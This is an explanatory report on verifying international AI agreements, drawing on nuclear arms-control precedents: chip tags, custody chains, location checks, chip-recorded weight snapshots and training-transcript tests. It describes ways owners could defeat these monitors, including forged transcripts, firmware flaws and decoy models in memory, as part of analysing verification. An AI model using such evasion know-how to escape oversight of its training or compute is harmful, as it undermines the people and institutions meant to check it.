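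A portal monitoring system watches a factory's exits to count every treaty-covered item that leaves. The best-known example began under the INF Treaty in July 1988, when up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Utah. Votkinsk had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages, so satellite images could not show which one was leaving the factory. The inspectors could examine any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, take X-ray images of missile canisters, and open up to eight canisters a year. They stayed until December 2009, later under START, and New START did not renew the arrangement.

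Chain of custody matters most for warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement, which no treaty has yet covered. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to withdraw and dismantle some of their short-range warheads, but Fetter notes in *A Comprehensive Transparency Regime For Warheads and Fissile Materials* that neither side could confirm that the other had done so.

In 2007, Britain and Norway began to practise how inspectors might track a nuclear weapon through dismantlement. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegians played the owners of a bomb and a British team played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. The bomb was a mock-up containing radioactive cobalt. The inspectors followed it and its parts through dismantlement, using tags, seals, cameras and radiation detectors at the doors. They could keep a credible chain of custody without seeing the secret parts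 of the work, but they could not use it to confirm that the object had been a real bomb at the start.

A warhead's owner may object even to attaching a tag to it, out of concern about safety and spying. Glaser, DeLand and colleagues revived a Sandia idea from the early 1990s in *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (2016), in which the tag stays beside the warhead instead of on it. At a short-notice inspection, the owner must present one tag for every warhead at the site. Like Fetter and Garwin, they had no solution for warheads hidden elsewhere.

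### A tag inside the chip

An AI chip can carry its tag in its own silicon. Shavit relies on a unique identifier that the manufacturer burns into each chip and that nobody can change afterwards. This meets the requirement that a tag be inseparable from the essential part of the tagged item, because the identifier is in the part that does the computing.

An identifying number alone is easy to copy, so the chip also needs a secret key that never leaves it. An inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it digitally with the key. The inspector then checks the signature against a public record to confirm that it came from the chip with the right key, since no other chip could have produced it. Fetter and Garwin's electronic tag was similar. It held a list of secret numbers that it would reveal one at a time and then erase.

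Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 are unregistered and carry numbers copied from registered chips. An inspector who reads 771 numbers at random, the yearly total in Shavit's example, has about a 6 per cent chance of finding the same number twice. If the key prevents anyone from copying a chip's identity, the inspector has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of finding an unregistered chip.

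This depends on keeping the key secret. Shavit lists resistance to key theft among his priorities for chip designers, and warns that a state might also corrupt the hardware before it leaves the supply chain. He leaves a full solution to others.

The chip's owner must also be able to trust that the tag is not being used to spy on them. Most leading AI chips come from American designers, and in July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the largest, Nvidia, to explain suspected "backdoors" in a chip it was selling in China. Fetter and Garwin had proposed that the inspecting side supply twice as many tags as needed, so that the other side could pick half at random and take them apart. Taking apart half of all AI chips would be far too expensive, but a buyer could examine a few from each batch. Shavit suggests that designers publish the plans of the chip's security hardware, as Google's OpenTitan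 project has done, so that distrustful governments can look for hidden functions.

A seal for chips would be a tamper-evident enclosure around the chip or the whole server. Fetter and Garwin described something similar for missiles, a mesh of optical fibre around the canister with gaps wide enough for engineers to adjust small parts. Anyone who cut the fibre to remove the missile would interrupt the light, and the tag would record the break. An enclosure for a server would have to let out much more heat and be cheap enough for millions of machines.

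### From wafer to owner

Shavit's chain of custody makes the last holder answerable for any loss. It begins at the chip factory, which prints many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Another company may cut the wafer into separate dies. A packaging plant then joins each die to its memory and mounts it to fit into a server. Shavit wants wafers and dies to travel securely and verifiably between these companies. The chain ends when the finished chip enters the chip-owner directory, but each resale extends it. If an owner reports the loss or destruction of many chips, Shavit wants the inspectorate to investigate whether the owner is lying.

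A chain of custody for chips has a better starting point than the one in the British-Norwegian exercise, because monitors at a chip factory could watch the chips being made. In the exercise, inspectors received an object that its owner had declared to be a bomb.

Some dies on every wafer are faulty, which complicates the count. A wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of Nvidia's H100. If a factory reports that 25 per cent of them failed when the true figure was 20 per cent, three good dies per wafer go unrecorded, or 30,000 for every 10,000 wafers. Monitors can therefore account for every chip only once each working chip has its number. Before that, they would also have to watch the testing and confirm that the factory destroys its rejects.

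Baker adds portal monitoring, modeled on Votkinsk. Monitors at a chip factory's gates would look for undeclared chips leaving and undeclared chipmaking machines or their parts entering. To support this, he proposes measuring the declared machines' output with instruments, checking the building against its plans, and tracking the factory's purchases of materials. Cameras and satellite positioning would follow chips in transit.

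The main difficulty is that chips are small. At Votkinsk, inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile. An H100 die has an area of 814 square millimetres and weighs about 1.5 grams, so 10,000 of them weigh roughly 15 kilograms and would fit in a suitcase. Monitors would have to search people as well as lorries. But a bare die is useless until a packaging plant has joined it to its memory, so a cheat would need that plant's help or a secret plant. Finished servers are far easier to watch, because those holding 10,000 chips weigh about 160 tonnes.

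Baker counts at least five layers of protection against a serious attempt to use many chips at undeclared places. At least two cover each way of making chips secretly or diverting them, at least two more cover storing and using them, and human informants add another. Inspections, cameras and informants form three layers of protection against tampering with declared chips. He thinks four measures combined could catch at least 90 per cent of attempts to get chips to undeclared places: the instruments on the machines, the search for undeclared machines, random checks for missing chips, and a waiting period before owners may scrap old chips.

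If the remaining layers were together as good as these four measures and failed independently of them, only one attempt in a hundred would escape both groups. But the layers are not fully independent, because inspections, cameras, gate monitors and instruments all need the state's permission. North Korea withdrew its permission for all of the IAEA's checks within days. Baker calls his judgement tentative, and his layers are most convincing when a state wants to cheat while staying in the treaty.

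### Numbers, repairs and old chips

The number of chips is a smaller obstacle to tagging than it might seem. For the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, Fetter and Garwin were prepared to tag more than 140,000 tanks, guns, aircraft and other weapons in 21 countries. They estimated that even at $15,000 a tag, the total would be about $2 billion, a small fraction of the cost of maintaining the forces. The final treaty did not use tags. There may be 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide, but the manufacturer can build in the tag at very little cost.

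Seals would be harder. If those chips were all H100s in servers of eight, someone would have to seal five million servers and replace every seal that an engineer broke for a legitimate reason. Checking the seals would be manageable. Under the sampling rule described earlier, about 9,200 checks would give a 90 per cent chance of noticing that someone had opened 1,250 servers to remove 10,000 chips, and the IAEA checks more seals than that every year.

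Nuclear containers can stay shut for years, but engineers often have good reason to open a server. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would have about 17 such faults a day. Even if only a few of them required opening a server, inspectors could not attend each repair. A seal on a server would work better if authorised engineers could open it and leave a record, and inspectors later checked that the chips inside still had the right identities.

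Missiles also stay with one owner, while companies sell and lease their chips, pledge them as collateral for loans, and sometimes go bankrupt. A customer in another country can also rent a chip without moving it, so a foreign developer could use it to train a forbidden model while its tag, seal and custody record remained in order.

Chips already sold have no chain of custody. Fetter and Garwin faced the same problem with missiles. They thought the factory gate was the ideal place to start counting a weapon not yet in production, but expected that states would usually have deployed many before agreeing on a limit. Inspectors would then have to start by finding and tagging the existing ones. The missile powers could do this because each knew where its own missiles were. A government that wanted to tag all the AI chips on its territory would first have to find out who had bought them.

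### What smuggling shows

Chip smuggling tests how well a chain of custody would hold when somebody has a strong reason to break it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion to China, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026). ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* cites a CNAS estimate that up to 40 per cent of China's capacity to train AI relies on smuggled chips. GeoComply sells location checks and so has an interest in a high figure, but Epoch AI's estimate is close, with smuggled chips making up about a third of China's total computing power.

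Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasted his claim with the open sale of restricted chips at a market in Shenzhen. In December 2026, Huang acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

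The smuggled chips had serial numbers, but no international body kept a register of them or sent inspectors to check them, so the smuggling does not show that tags failed. A register and random checks might well have exposed the typical route, in which a buyer in a third country sends the chips on.

A more troubling problem for Shavit's design is that front companies could buy chips directly from the factory. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips this way from TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker. If so, the chips left the factory openly, and monitors at the gate would have counted them correctly, but the directory would have listed the wrong owners. Making the last holder answerable has little effect if that holder is a shell company that can vanish. Shavit's chain therefore also needs someone to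 investigate the buyers, and neither missile inspectors nor the IAEA's seals offer much of a model for that.

### Checking where a chip is

In the United States, the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make companies verify the location of advanced chips after export. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (November 2026), the bill would allow them to do this through facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves.

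The signalling method uses the speed of light. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the computer measures the time *t* that this takes. No signal can travel faster than light, at speed *c*, so the chip's distance *D* satisfies

*D* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2.

If a chip replies to a signal within a thousandth of a second, it is within 150 kilometres of the sender. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. In 1989, Fetter and Garwin recommended that a tag's reply include coded location and time, to stop a cheat from answering with a valid tag somewhere else. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated the delay method on H100s.

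The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

Nvidia's later actions support him. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips and estimated their locations partly from signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).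 Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that Nvidia will also send inspectors to check sites in person. A hundred thousand chips is well under 1 per cent of the world's stock, and Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement.

By 4 December the leaders of both houses of Congress had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged". Fetter and Garwin had wanted the same for missiles almost 40 years earlier. Tagging under the Act would not turn a numerical limit into a ban on untagged chips, because the Act sets no such limit and does not cover most chips in the United States.

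The Chip Security Act's inspections may also be weaker than nuclear ones. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March refers only to "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose any requirement. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the objection is consistent with the IAEA's practice of making some visits unannounced.

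Critics and supporters disagree about whether the signals are safe and reliable enough. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, warns that attackers could exploit the tracking functions. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill. It concedes that software checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large projects, which would have to disguise the location of thousands of chips at once. That argument is reasonable for export controls, which succeed if they catch most smugglers, but treaty verification would have to withstand a government that controls the building, the network and the staff.

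The checks are also too imprecise for treaty inspectors, who would need to know which building a chip is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip in Singapore has not gone to Beijing, but not to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian data centres across the strait.

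A tag that revealed a missile's position would have been unacceptable because an enemy could have used it to target the missile. Data centres do not move and are often visible from space, so their owners have less to lose from revealing where their chips are. False alarms are a greater worry. A chip that does not respond may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or in storage. If one chip in a thousand were unresponsive for an innocent reason, a worldwide stock of 40 million would contain 40,000 such chips at any time, four times as many as the imagined warehouse held. Investigators would have to look for groups of chips from one buyer that stopped responding together, and then send someone to the registered address.

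## Unattended monitoring and records kept by the chip

An AI chip can take part in a forbidden training run between inspections without leaving its registered building. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at enrichment plants, where the operator can enrich uranium further than declared while the centrifuges stay in place. The IAEA therefore uses unattended monitoring, in which cameras and sensors record at a site while no inspector is present. Shavit proposed that each AI chip record some of its own work, so that inspectors could later compare the record with the owner's account.

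### Recording while the inspectors are away

Around 2020 the IAEA had 1,563 surveillance cameras and monitored 137 facilities remotely, according to agency figures republished by the American Nuclear Society. The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* explains that the cameras watch stores, used-fuel ponds and the passages nuclear material can move through. They take still pictures, which use less battery power than video and are easier to review, at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more. In a store where moving anything requires a crane, a picture every few minutes is enough. Software detects movement, and inspectors check whether it matches the operations the plant reported.

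The IAEA also installs detectors, because a picture of a container does not show what is inside. At reactors that replace fuel several times a day, radiation detectors count the used fuel bundles as they move from the core to the pond. At research reactors, sensors measure the flow and temperature of the cooling water, and inspectors can use these measurements to calculate the reactor's power. A reactor running above its declared power may be producing plutonium.

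Another instrument measures enrichment inside the pipes of a centrifuge plant. A detector measures gamma rays to find the amount of uranium-235 in the pipe, and pressure and temperature readings are used to calculate the total amount of uranium. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the enrichment. If a stretch of pipe holds 10 grams of uranium, 0.4 grams of uranium-235 would mean an enrichment of 4 per cent, which is normal for power station fuel, and 2 grams would mean 20 per cent. The IAEA first used the instrument in January 2016, at Iran's Natanz plant.

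This equipment stays for months in buildings that the inspected party controls. ESARDA's *Containment and Surveillance* (2008), from the European association for safeguards research, sets two basic requirements. A device must work without failure while inspectors are away, which may be for three months, and inspectors must be able to recognise falsified data.

According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), the agency tests each unattended system for at least 90 days before installing it and equips it with backup power. Housings reveal tampering, and digital signatures show which device produced the data and whether anyone has altered them. Each record also needs a reliable timestamp, because otherwise an operator could show inspectors old pictures of an undisturbed store while emptying it. The agency encrypts some measurements because an operator who knew an instrument's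 exact errors could divert small amounts of material without exceeding them.

If someone compromises a component critical to a device's security, the IAEA can no longer base conclusions on that device's data. But a fault or an alarm does not prove diversion, and inspectors can settle the question by measuring the material again. Maintaining continuity of knowledge saves them from having to remeasure. Where remeasuring would be difficult, the agency normally uses two surveillance or sealing measures together.

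### What the IAEA lost in Iran

Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran accepted extra monitoring, including at workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran stopped the extra inspections in February 2021. The news site IranWire reported that the monitoring cameras would keep running for three months. Iran kept the recordings and did not show them to the IAEA. In September, the two sides agreed on new memory cards and servicing so the cameras could keep recording, according to UN News' *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme* (2021), but the agency still could not see the recordings.

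In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the cameras. The IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and would not be able to restore it. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, because Iran's basic safeguards agreement remained in force.

Inspectors lost that access in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA estimated that Iran by then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, more than ten times the agency's "significant quantity". Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began, and inspectors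 had planned to visit it the next day. Seventeen months later, they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

If inspectors return to Iran, they can measure whatever uranium it presents and compare it with the last verified stock. They have no such baseline for centrifuges, because they do not know how many Iran made while the agency could not watch. A gap in monitoring AI chips would be more like the gap in the centrifuge records. The 10,000 chips described earlier could complete a run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Inspectors who returned after that might find every chip in its place, but counting the chips would not show what they had computed.

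Shavit would treat a state's refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. The refusal would alert other governments, but they still would not know what model the state had trained or what the model could do.

### How a chip would record its own work

Shavit's scheme relies on firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip's basic functions. It has five steps:

1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
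2. The chip saves a weight snapshot to storage that the owner controls. The snapshot usually contains only part of the model, because developers divide large models among many chips.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the snapshot and stores it in memory that the owner cannot write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts, then waits for confirmation before resuming work.
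4. An inspector later obtains the hash, and the owner must supply the matching weights and a training transcript that accounts for them.
5. The two sides test whether training in the way the transcript describes would have produced those weights.

Snapshots must occur at random times because an owner who knew when the next one was due could load a harmless model just beforehand. The owner can safely keep the copied weights, since any change to them would produce a different hash.

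A snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers, so an unrelated training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones. But an inspector cannot learn much from the snapshot alone, because it does not reveal the rest of the model or even the model's size. Inspectors can use the transcript's data, settings and checkpoints (complete copies of the weights, saved at intervals) to calculate the size of the run, search the data for forbidden material and test the finished model.

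Owners would need transcripts for small runs too, because a snapshot does not show the size of the run it came from. A transcript with 100 checkpoints of a trillion-weight model would need at least 200 terabytes for the checkpoints alone, since each takes up at least two terabytes.

Snapshots would also slow training. The chips in a large run work in step, so when one pauses, the others may have to wait. At Shavit's rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, 10,000 chips would save 1,000 snapshots a day. If each delayed the run by a second, the owner would lose about 1 per cent of the available time. With 100,000 chips, the loss would be almost 12 per cent. Saving snapshots a tenth as often would reduce this loss, but fewer chips would hold evidence when inspectors arrived. In Shavit's earlier example, inspectors would then need about 2,830 checks a year instead of 771.

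The firmware must also find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of the chip's memory. Shavit suggests saving a copy of the running program too, so that inspectors can work out where the weights were. To stop owners replacing the firmware, chips would accept only versions signed by the chipmaker and block a return to older versions that kept no records. Nvidia had used similar firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips, though miners had found ways round the limit by 2022. Shavit acknowledges, but does not solve, the problem that a chipmaker might help a government cheat by signing firmware with a secret way to turn the recording off.

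### Checking the owner's account

Repeating the whole run would be the most direct way to check a transcript, but an inspectorate that did this for every run would need as much computing power as all the developers it inspected. The results also would not match exactly, because small variations in the hardware make even identical runs diverge.

Shavit started from a method that required less computation, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues had proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) for purposes unrelated to treaties. It was meant to let the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it, and to let developers who split training among untrusted computers check that each had done its part.

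In proof-of-learning, the developer keeps a log of the data used at each step and the weights at regular intervals. A verifier chooses some segments of the run, starts from the weights recorded at the beginning of each, and repeats the training steps. Let *W* be the recorded weights at the end of a segment and *W*′ the weights from the repeat. The verifier accepts the segment if

‖*W* − *W*′‖ < ε.

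The left side measures the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε allows for the variations in the hardware.

Rerunning segments is another form of sampling, and it is much better at exposing a largely invented transcript than a single false segment. If 50 of a transcript's 1,000 segments are false, rerunning 45 at random takes about 4.5 per cent of the computation used in the original training and gives a 90 per cent chance of including a false one. If only one segment is false, the verifier would have to rerun 900 for the same chance.

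Jia and colleagues argued that forging a convincing log from a finished model would take at least as much computing as training the model, so a thief would have no incentive to forge one to save computing. But other researchers later published ways to forge logs that passed the original checks.

Shavit's problem, which he called proof of training transcript, is harder than the one Jia and colleagues studied. Their imagined thief may have the training data and settings, but does not know the random choices behind the original run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A Prover who has broken a treaty knows these too, and can use the true transcript to construct a false one. The Prover may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original training. Inspectors would have only part of the model's weights from the chip to compare with the transcript. Shavit left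 a provably secure method to future research.

He did suggest ways to make forgery harder. An owner might report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from random weights but really continuing the last. To prevent this, the rules could require every run to start from weights produced by a known random-number generator, which inspectors could reproduce. Chips could also record a hash of the planned data and settings before training began. The owner would not yet know which weights a later snapshot would contain, so could not choose false data to match them. Inspectors could keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that owners had to submit transcripts without knowing how inspectors would examine them.

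### Testing the method on small models

Three months after Shavit's paper, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reported experiments on part of the problem. The question was whether a verifier, given the developer's reported training data, weights and code, could tell if the model had really been trained on that data.

They trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It processed about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in 18,000 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000. They also studied three published models from the Pythia family, the largest with a billion weights.

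Their main test uses the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. Researchers measure prediction errors by a quantity called loss. For a passage *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues defined memorisation as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on *d*.

A model's memorisation of a passage rises sharply at the first checkpoint after training on it, then gradually fades. If a developer reports the true data for each segment of training, memorisation of that data should usually peak at the checkpoint at the end of that segment. In most of the experiments, testing 1 per cent of the data was enough to see the pattern.

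A second safeguard uses a hash of the whole dataset to set the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one character of the dataset produces a different order, so a cheat cannot easily invent a second dataset that would have led to the same finished model.

Choi and colleagues then tried to deceive their own tests:

| Deception | Result of the memorisation test | Other evidence |
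|---|---|---|
| Join parts of two separate runs to hide some of the data | Memorisation of earlier data stops abruptly at the join | The weights change unusually far between two checkpoints |
| Invent checkpoints by blending two real ones | The usual peaks are missing | None needed |
| Train on extra, undeclared data in one segment | No sign of the deception | The weights change too much, and rerunning the segment gives a different result |
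| Claim more data than the model trained on | The missing data show up, even when only 5 per cent is missing | Rerunning the segment could confirm it |

Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests would add 1.3 per cent to the computation used in training, not counting any segments the verifier reruns. For the 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP run described earlier, that would be about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than was used to train GPT-3. The 10,000 chips that did the training could finish the tests in a little over a day. But Shavit wanted the two sides to run such tests on a neutral computing cluster to protect the developer's secrets. A cluster with 100 of the same chips would take about 130 days.

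The memorisation test cannot reveal undeclared data, because the verifier does not know which passages to test. In the experiments, undeclared additions of ordinary text equal to half of a segment, or of computer code equal to 5 per cent, produced suspicious changes in the weights. Choi and colleagues warn that a modest addition to only a few segments could still escape detection. Such an addition would matter little for a limit on total computing but more for a ban on certain data, since a small collection of specialised texts might be enough to teach a model something dangerous.

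The methods also do not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The developer cannot fix the data in advance, because the model produces it during training. Shavit had raised the same problem with his plan to record a hash before a run. The problem has since become more serious, because reinforcement learning is now a large part of training leading models.

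The experiments were also tiny by current standards. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one five-millionth of the 10,000-chip example. Memorisation became clearer as the models got larger, which is encouraging, but it also appeared weaker near the end of training. Choi and colleagues tested whether a transcript matched a set of weights. They did not test whether an owner could stop a chip from saving those weights, so the experiments don't show that the chip's own record would be reliable.

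### Who controls the instrument

Like the IAEA's cameras, the snapshots in Shavit's proposal record what happened between visits, and inspectors compare them with the owner's account. But the snapshots are much less frequent. A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes takes 1,440 in ten days, whereas a chip at Shavit's proposed rate would save one snapshot on average. This low rate is enough only because a large training run uses many chips for a long time. A short job on a few chips could easily leave no record.

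The IAEA's own sensors are also separate from the material they measure and from the operator's machinery, whereas Shavit's recorder is part of the chip under inspection, which belongs to the Prover. He acknowledges that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip could defeat the protections on its firmware, so he does not rely on reports that chips send remotely. Inspectors would still have to examine sampled chips for tampering, aided by tamper-evident packaging.

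Inspectors can use an instrument that the inspected party owns. In one plutonium-processing area, the operator owns a network of 142 neutron detectors that it shares with the inspectors, who authenticate the results. The detectors measure neutrons, which plutonium emits regardless of what the operator reports. To deceive the inspectors, the operator would have to tamper with the system or imitate the expected radiation. A model's weights, however, are numbers in a computer's memory, and a developer can write any numbers there. If an owner found a way to leave a harmless model in the memory that the firmware reads and keep the real one elsewhere, the firmware could produce a correctly signed snapshot of the wrong model.

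A successful attack on firmware might also spread much further than tampering with a camera. Each camera has to be physically altered separately, but an owner who finds a flaw in a chip's firmware may be able to exploit it on every chip of the same type. Inspecting more chips would not help if the attack left no physical damage and the false records passed every test.

### Monitoring devices beside the chip

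Some later designs put the monitoring in a separate device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes an additional processor that sits beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, and monitors its work. This processor can be much simpler than the AI chip, which makes it easier for distrustful governments to examine.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) also proposed attaching separate monitoring devices to AI chips. These would supplement the chips' own security features and human sources such as whistleblowers, so a state could not escape detection merely by defeating the chips' firmware. If inspectors supplied the devices, the arrangement would be closer to the IAEA's. Inspectors could also attach them to older chips that lack the security features Shavit's proposal requires.

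One possible device is a network tap, which records some of the data passing through the cables between chips. Chips working together on a large training run constantly exchange results. The tap could save hashes of random portions of this traffic, and the owner would later have to reproduce the same traffic by rerunning the declared work. Storing all the traffic would be impractical, since one 400-gigabit connection at full speed carries about 4.3 petabytes a day. The tap would also miss work that stayed inside one server, and small hardware variations could change the hashes even when an honest owner reran the work.

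Sensors could instead measure how much electricity the chips use. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. Like the neutron detectors, these sensors would measure a physical quantity and need no access to the owner's data. But they could not identify the training data or show what the model had learned, and an owner could disguise the pattern by running extra calculations.

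These designs are much less mature than the IAEA's equipment. Baker and his co-authors noted in 2025 that many of the technologies they described still had to be built or stress-tested. Nvidia's location-tracking software is already in use, but it comes from the chipmaker and runs on the owners' machines. Estimating a chip's location also requires far less information than showing which model it helped to train.

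Simple devices could be useful before anyone solves the transcript problem. An earlier IAEA enrichment monitor only confirmed that the gas in the pipes was low-enriched uranium, and raised an alarm if it could not. It did not give inspectors an exact percentage. A similar device for a data centre might report only whether thousands of chips were working together on one large job. An inspector could then ask the owner for a transcript of that job, instead of relying on every chip to have saved a snapshot.

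## Inspecting without revealing secrets

To check what a data centre's chips have computed, inspectors may have to examine the owner's most valuable secrets. Military inspections raise the same difficulty, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that it is the main obstacle to agreements on weapons. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but anything else it reveals may help a rival in a war or an arms race.

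### How much a state can afford to show

In simplified form, Coe and Vaynman's model compares two levels of access. Let *a*ₘᵢₙ be the least access that would deter cheating, because a cheat would expect inspectors to notice. Let *a*ₘₐₓ be the most a state can allow before its rival would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. If satellites and spies are not enough on their own, the two sides can agree only if

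*a*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *a*ₘₐₓ.

Inspectors need more access when a weapon is small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods. A state can allow less access when it keeps other secrets in the same place. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could see under construction, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

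Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings show that he and his officials discussed this danger in meetings. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war, though this cannot be tested. The case still counts against Shavit's rule that refusing an inspection is a sign of guilt, because a state may refuse in order to protect a different secret.

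In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites. The two sides agreed on more limited access. At the Soviet missile factory, American inspectors would have a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

Data centres are a mixed case by these standards. Private companies own most of them, which should make inspections less dangerous to the state. But an intelligence agency may use the same chips, and inspectors may need to examine the company's main secret, its model.

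### Escorts, covers and information barriers

The simplest protection is an escort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that in nuclear inspections, representatives of the host (the inspected state) accompany the inspectors at all times. Under managed access in a chemical challenge inspection, the host may also remove papers, shroud equipment and log off computers. These measures work if the evidence is somewhere else, such as in a chemical tank, but in a data centre, logging off the computers would hide the evidence too.

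Under New START, inspectors chose a missile and the host showed them its warheads, each of which could be under its own soft cover. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the total with the declaration. If the host said an object was not nuclear, they could check it with a neutron detector. They did not need to know anything about a warhead's design. Mittelsteadt's quarantine zones, the closed parts of a drone, apply the same principle to software.

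Under New START, a covered object could be a dummy, but this hardly mattered because a dummy would have counted against the state's allowance. A treaty that requires states to dismantle warheads does give them a reason to use dummies, since a state could hand over a fake and keep the real warhead. Inspectors then have to measure the object, and the measurements would reveal its design.

The usual way to inspect a warhead without revealing secrets is to use an information barrier. A detector measures the warhead's radiation, a computer inside the device analyses the result, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on such a system to confirm that an object contained plutonium of a suitable composition and above a minimum mass.

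In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain why such devices are hard to agree on. The host has to be certain that the device will not leak what it measures, and the inspector has to be certain that the green light is genuine, although the device will probably stay with the host between visits. More complicated electronics make it harder to satisfy either of them. A test of agreed properties has a further weakness, because the host knows the thresholds and can work out what it could remove without failing.

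### A test that never measures the secret

In the 1980s the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace its use for warheads to 2012. The best-known version comes from Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014).

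Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to prove that they hold the same number without revealing it. With a total of 100, the figure The Register (2014) uses, the game goes like this:

1. Suppose each cup holds 30 marbles. Out of Bob's sight, Alice puts 100 − 30 = 70 marbles into each of two buckets.
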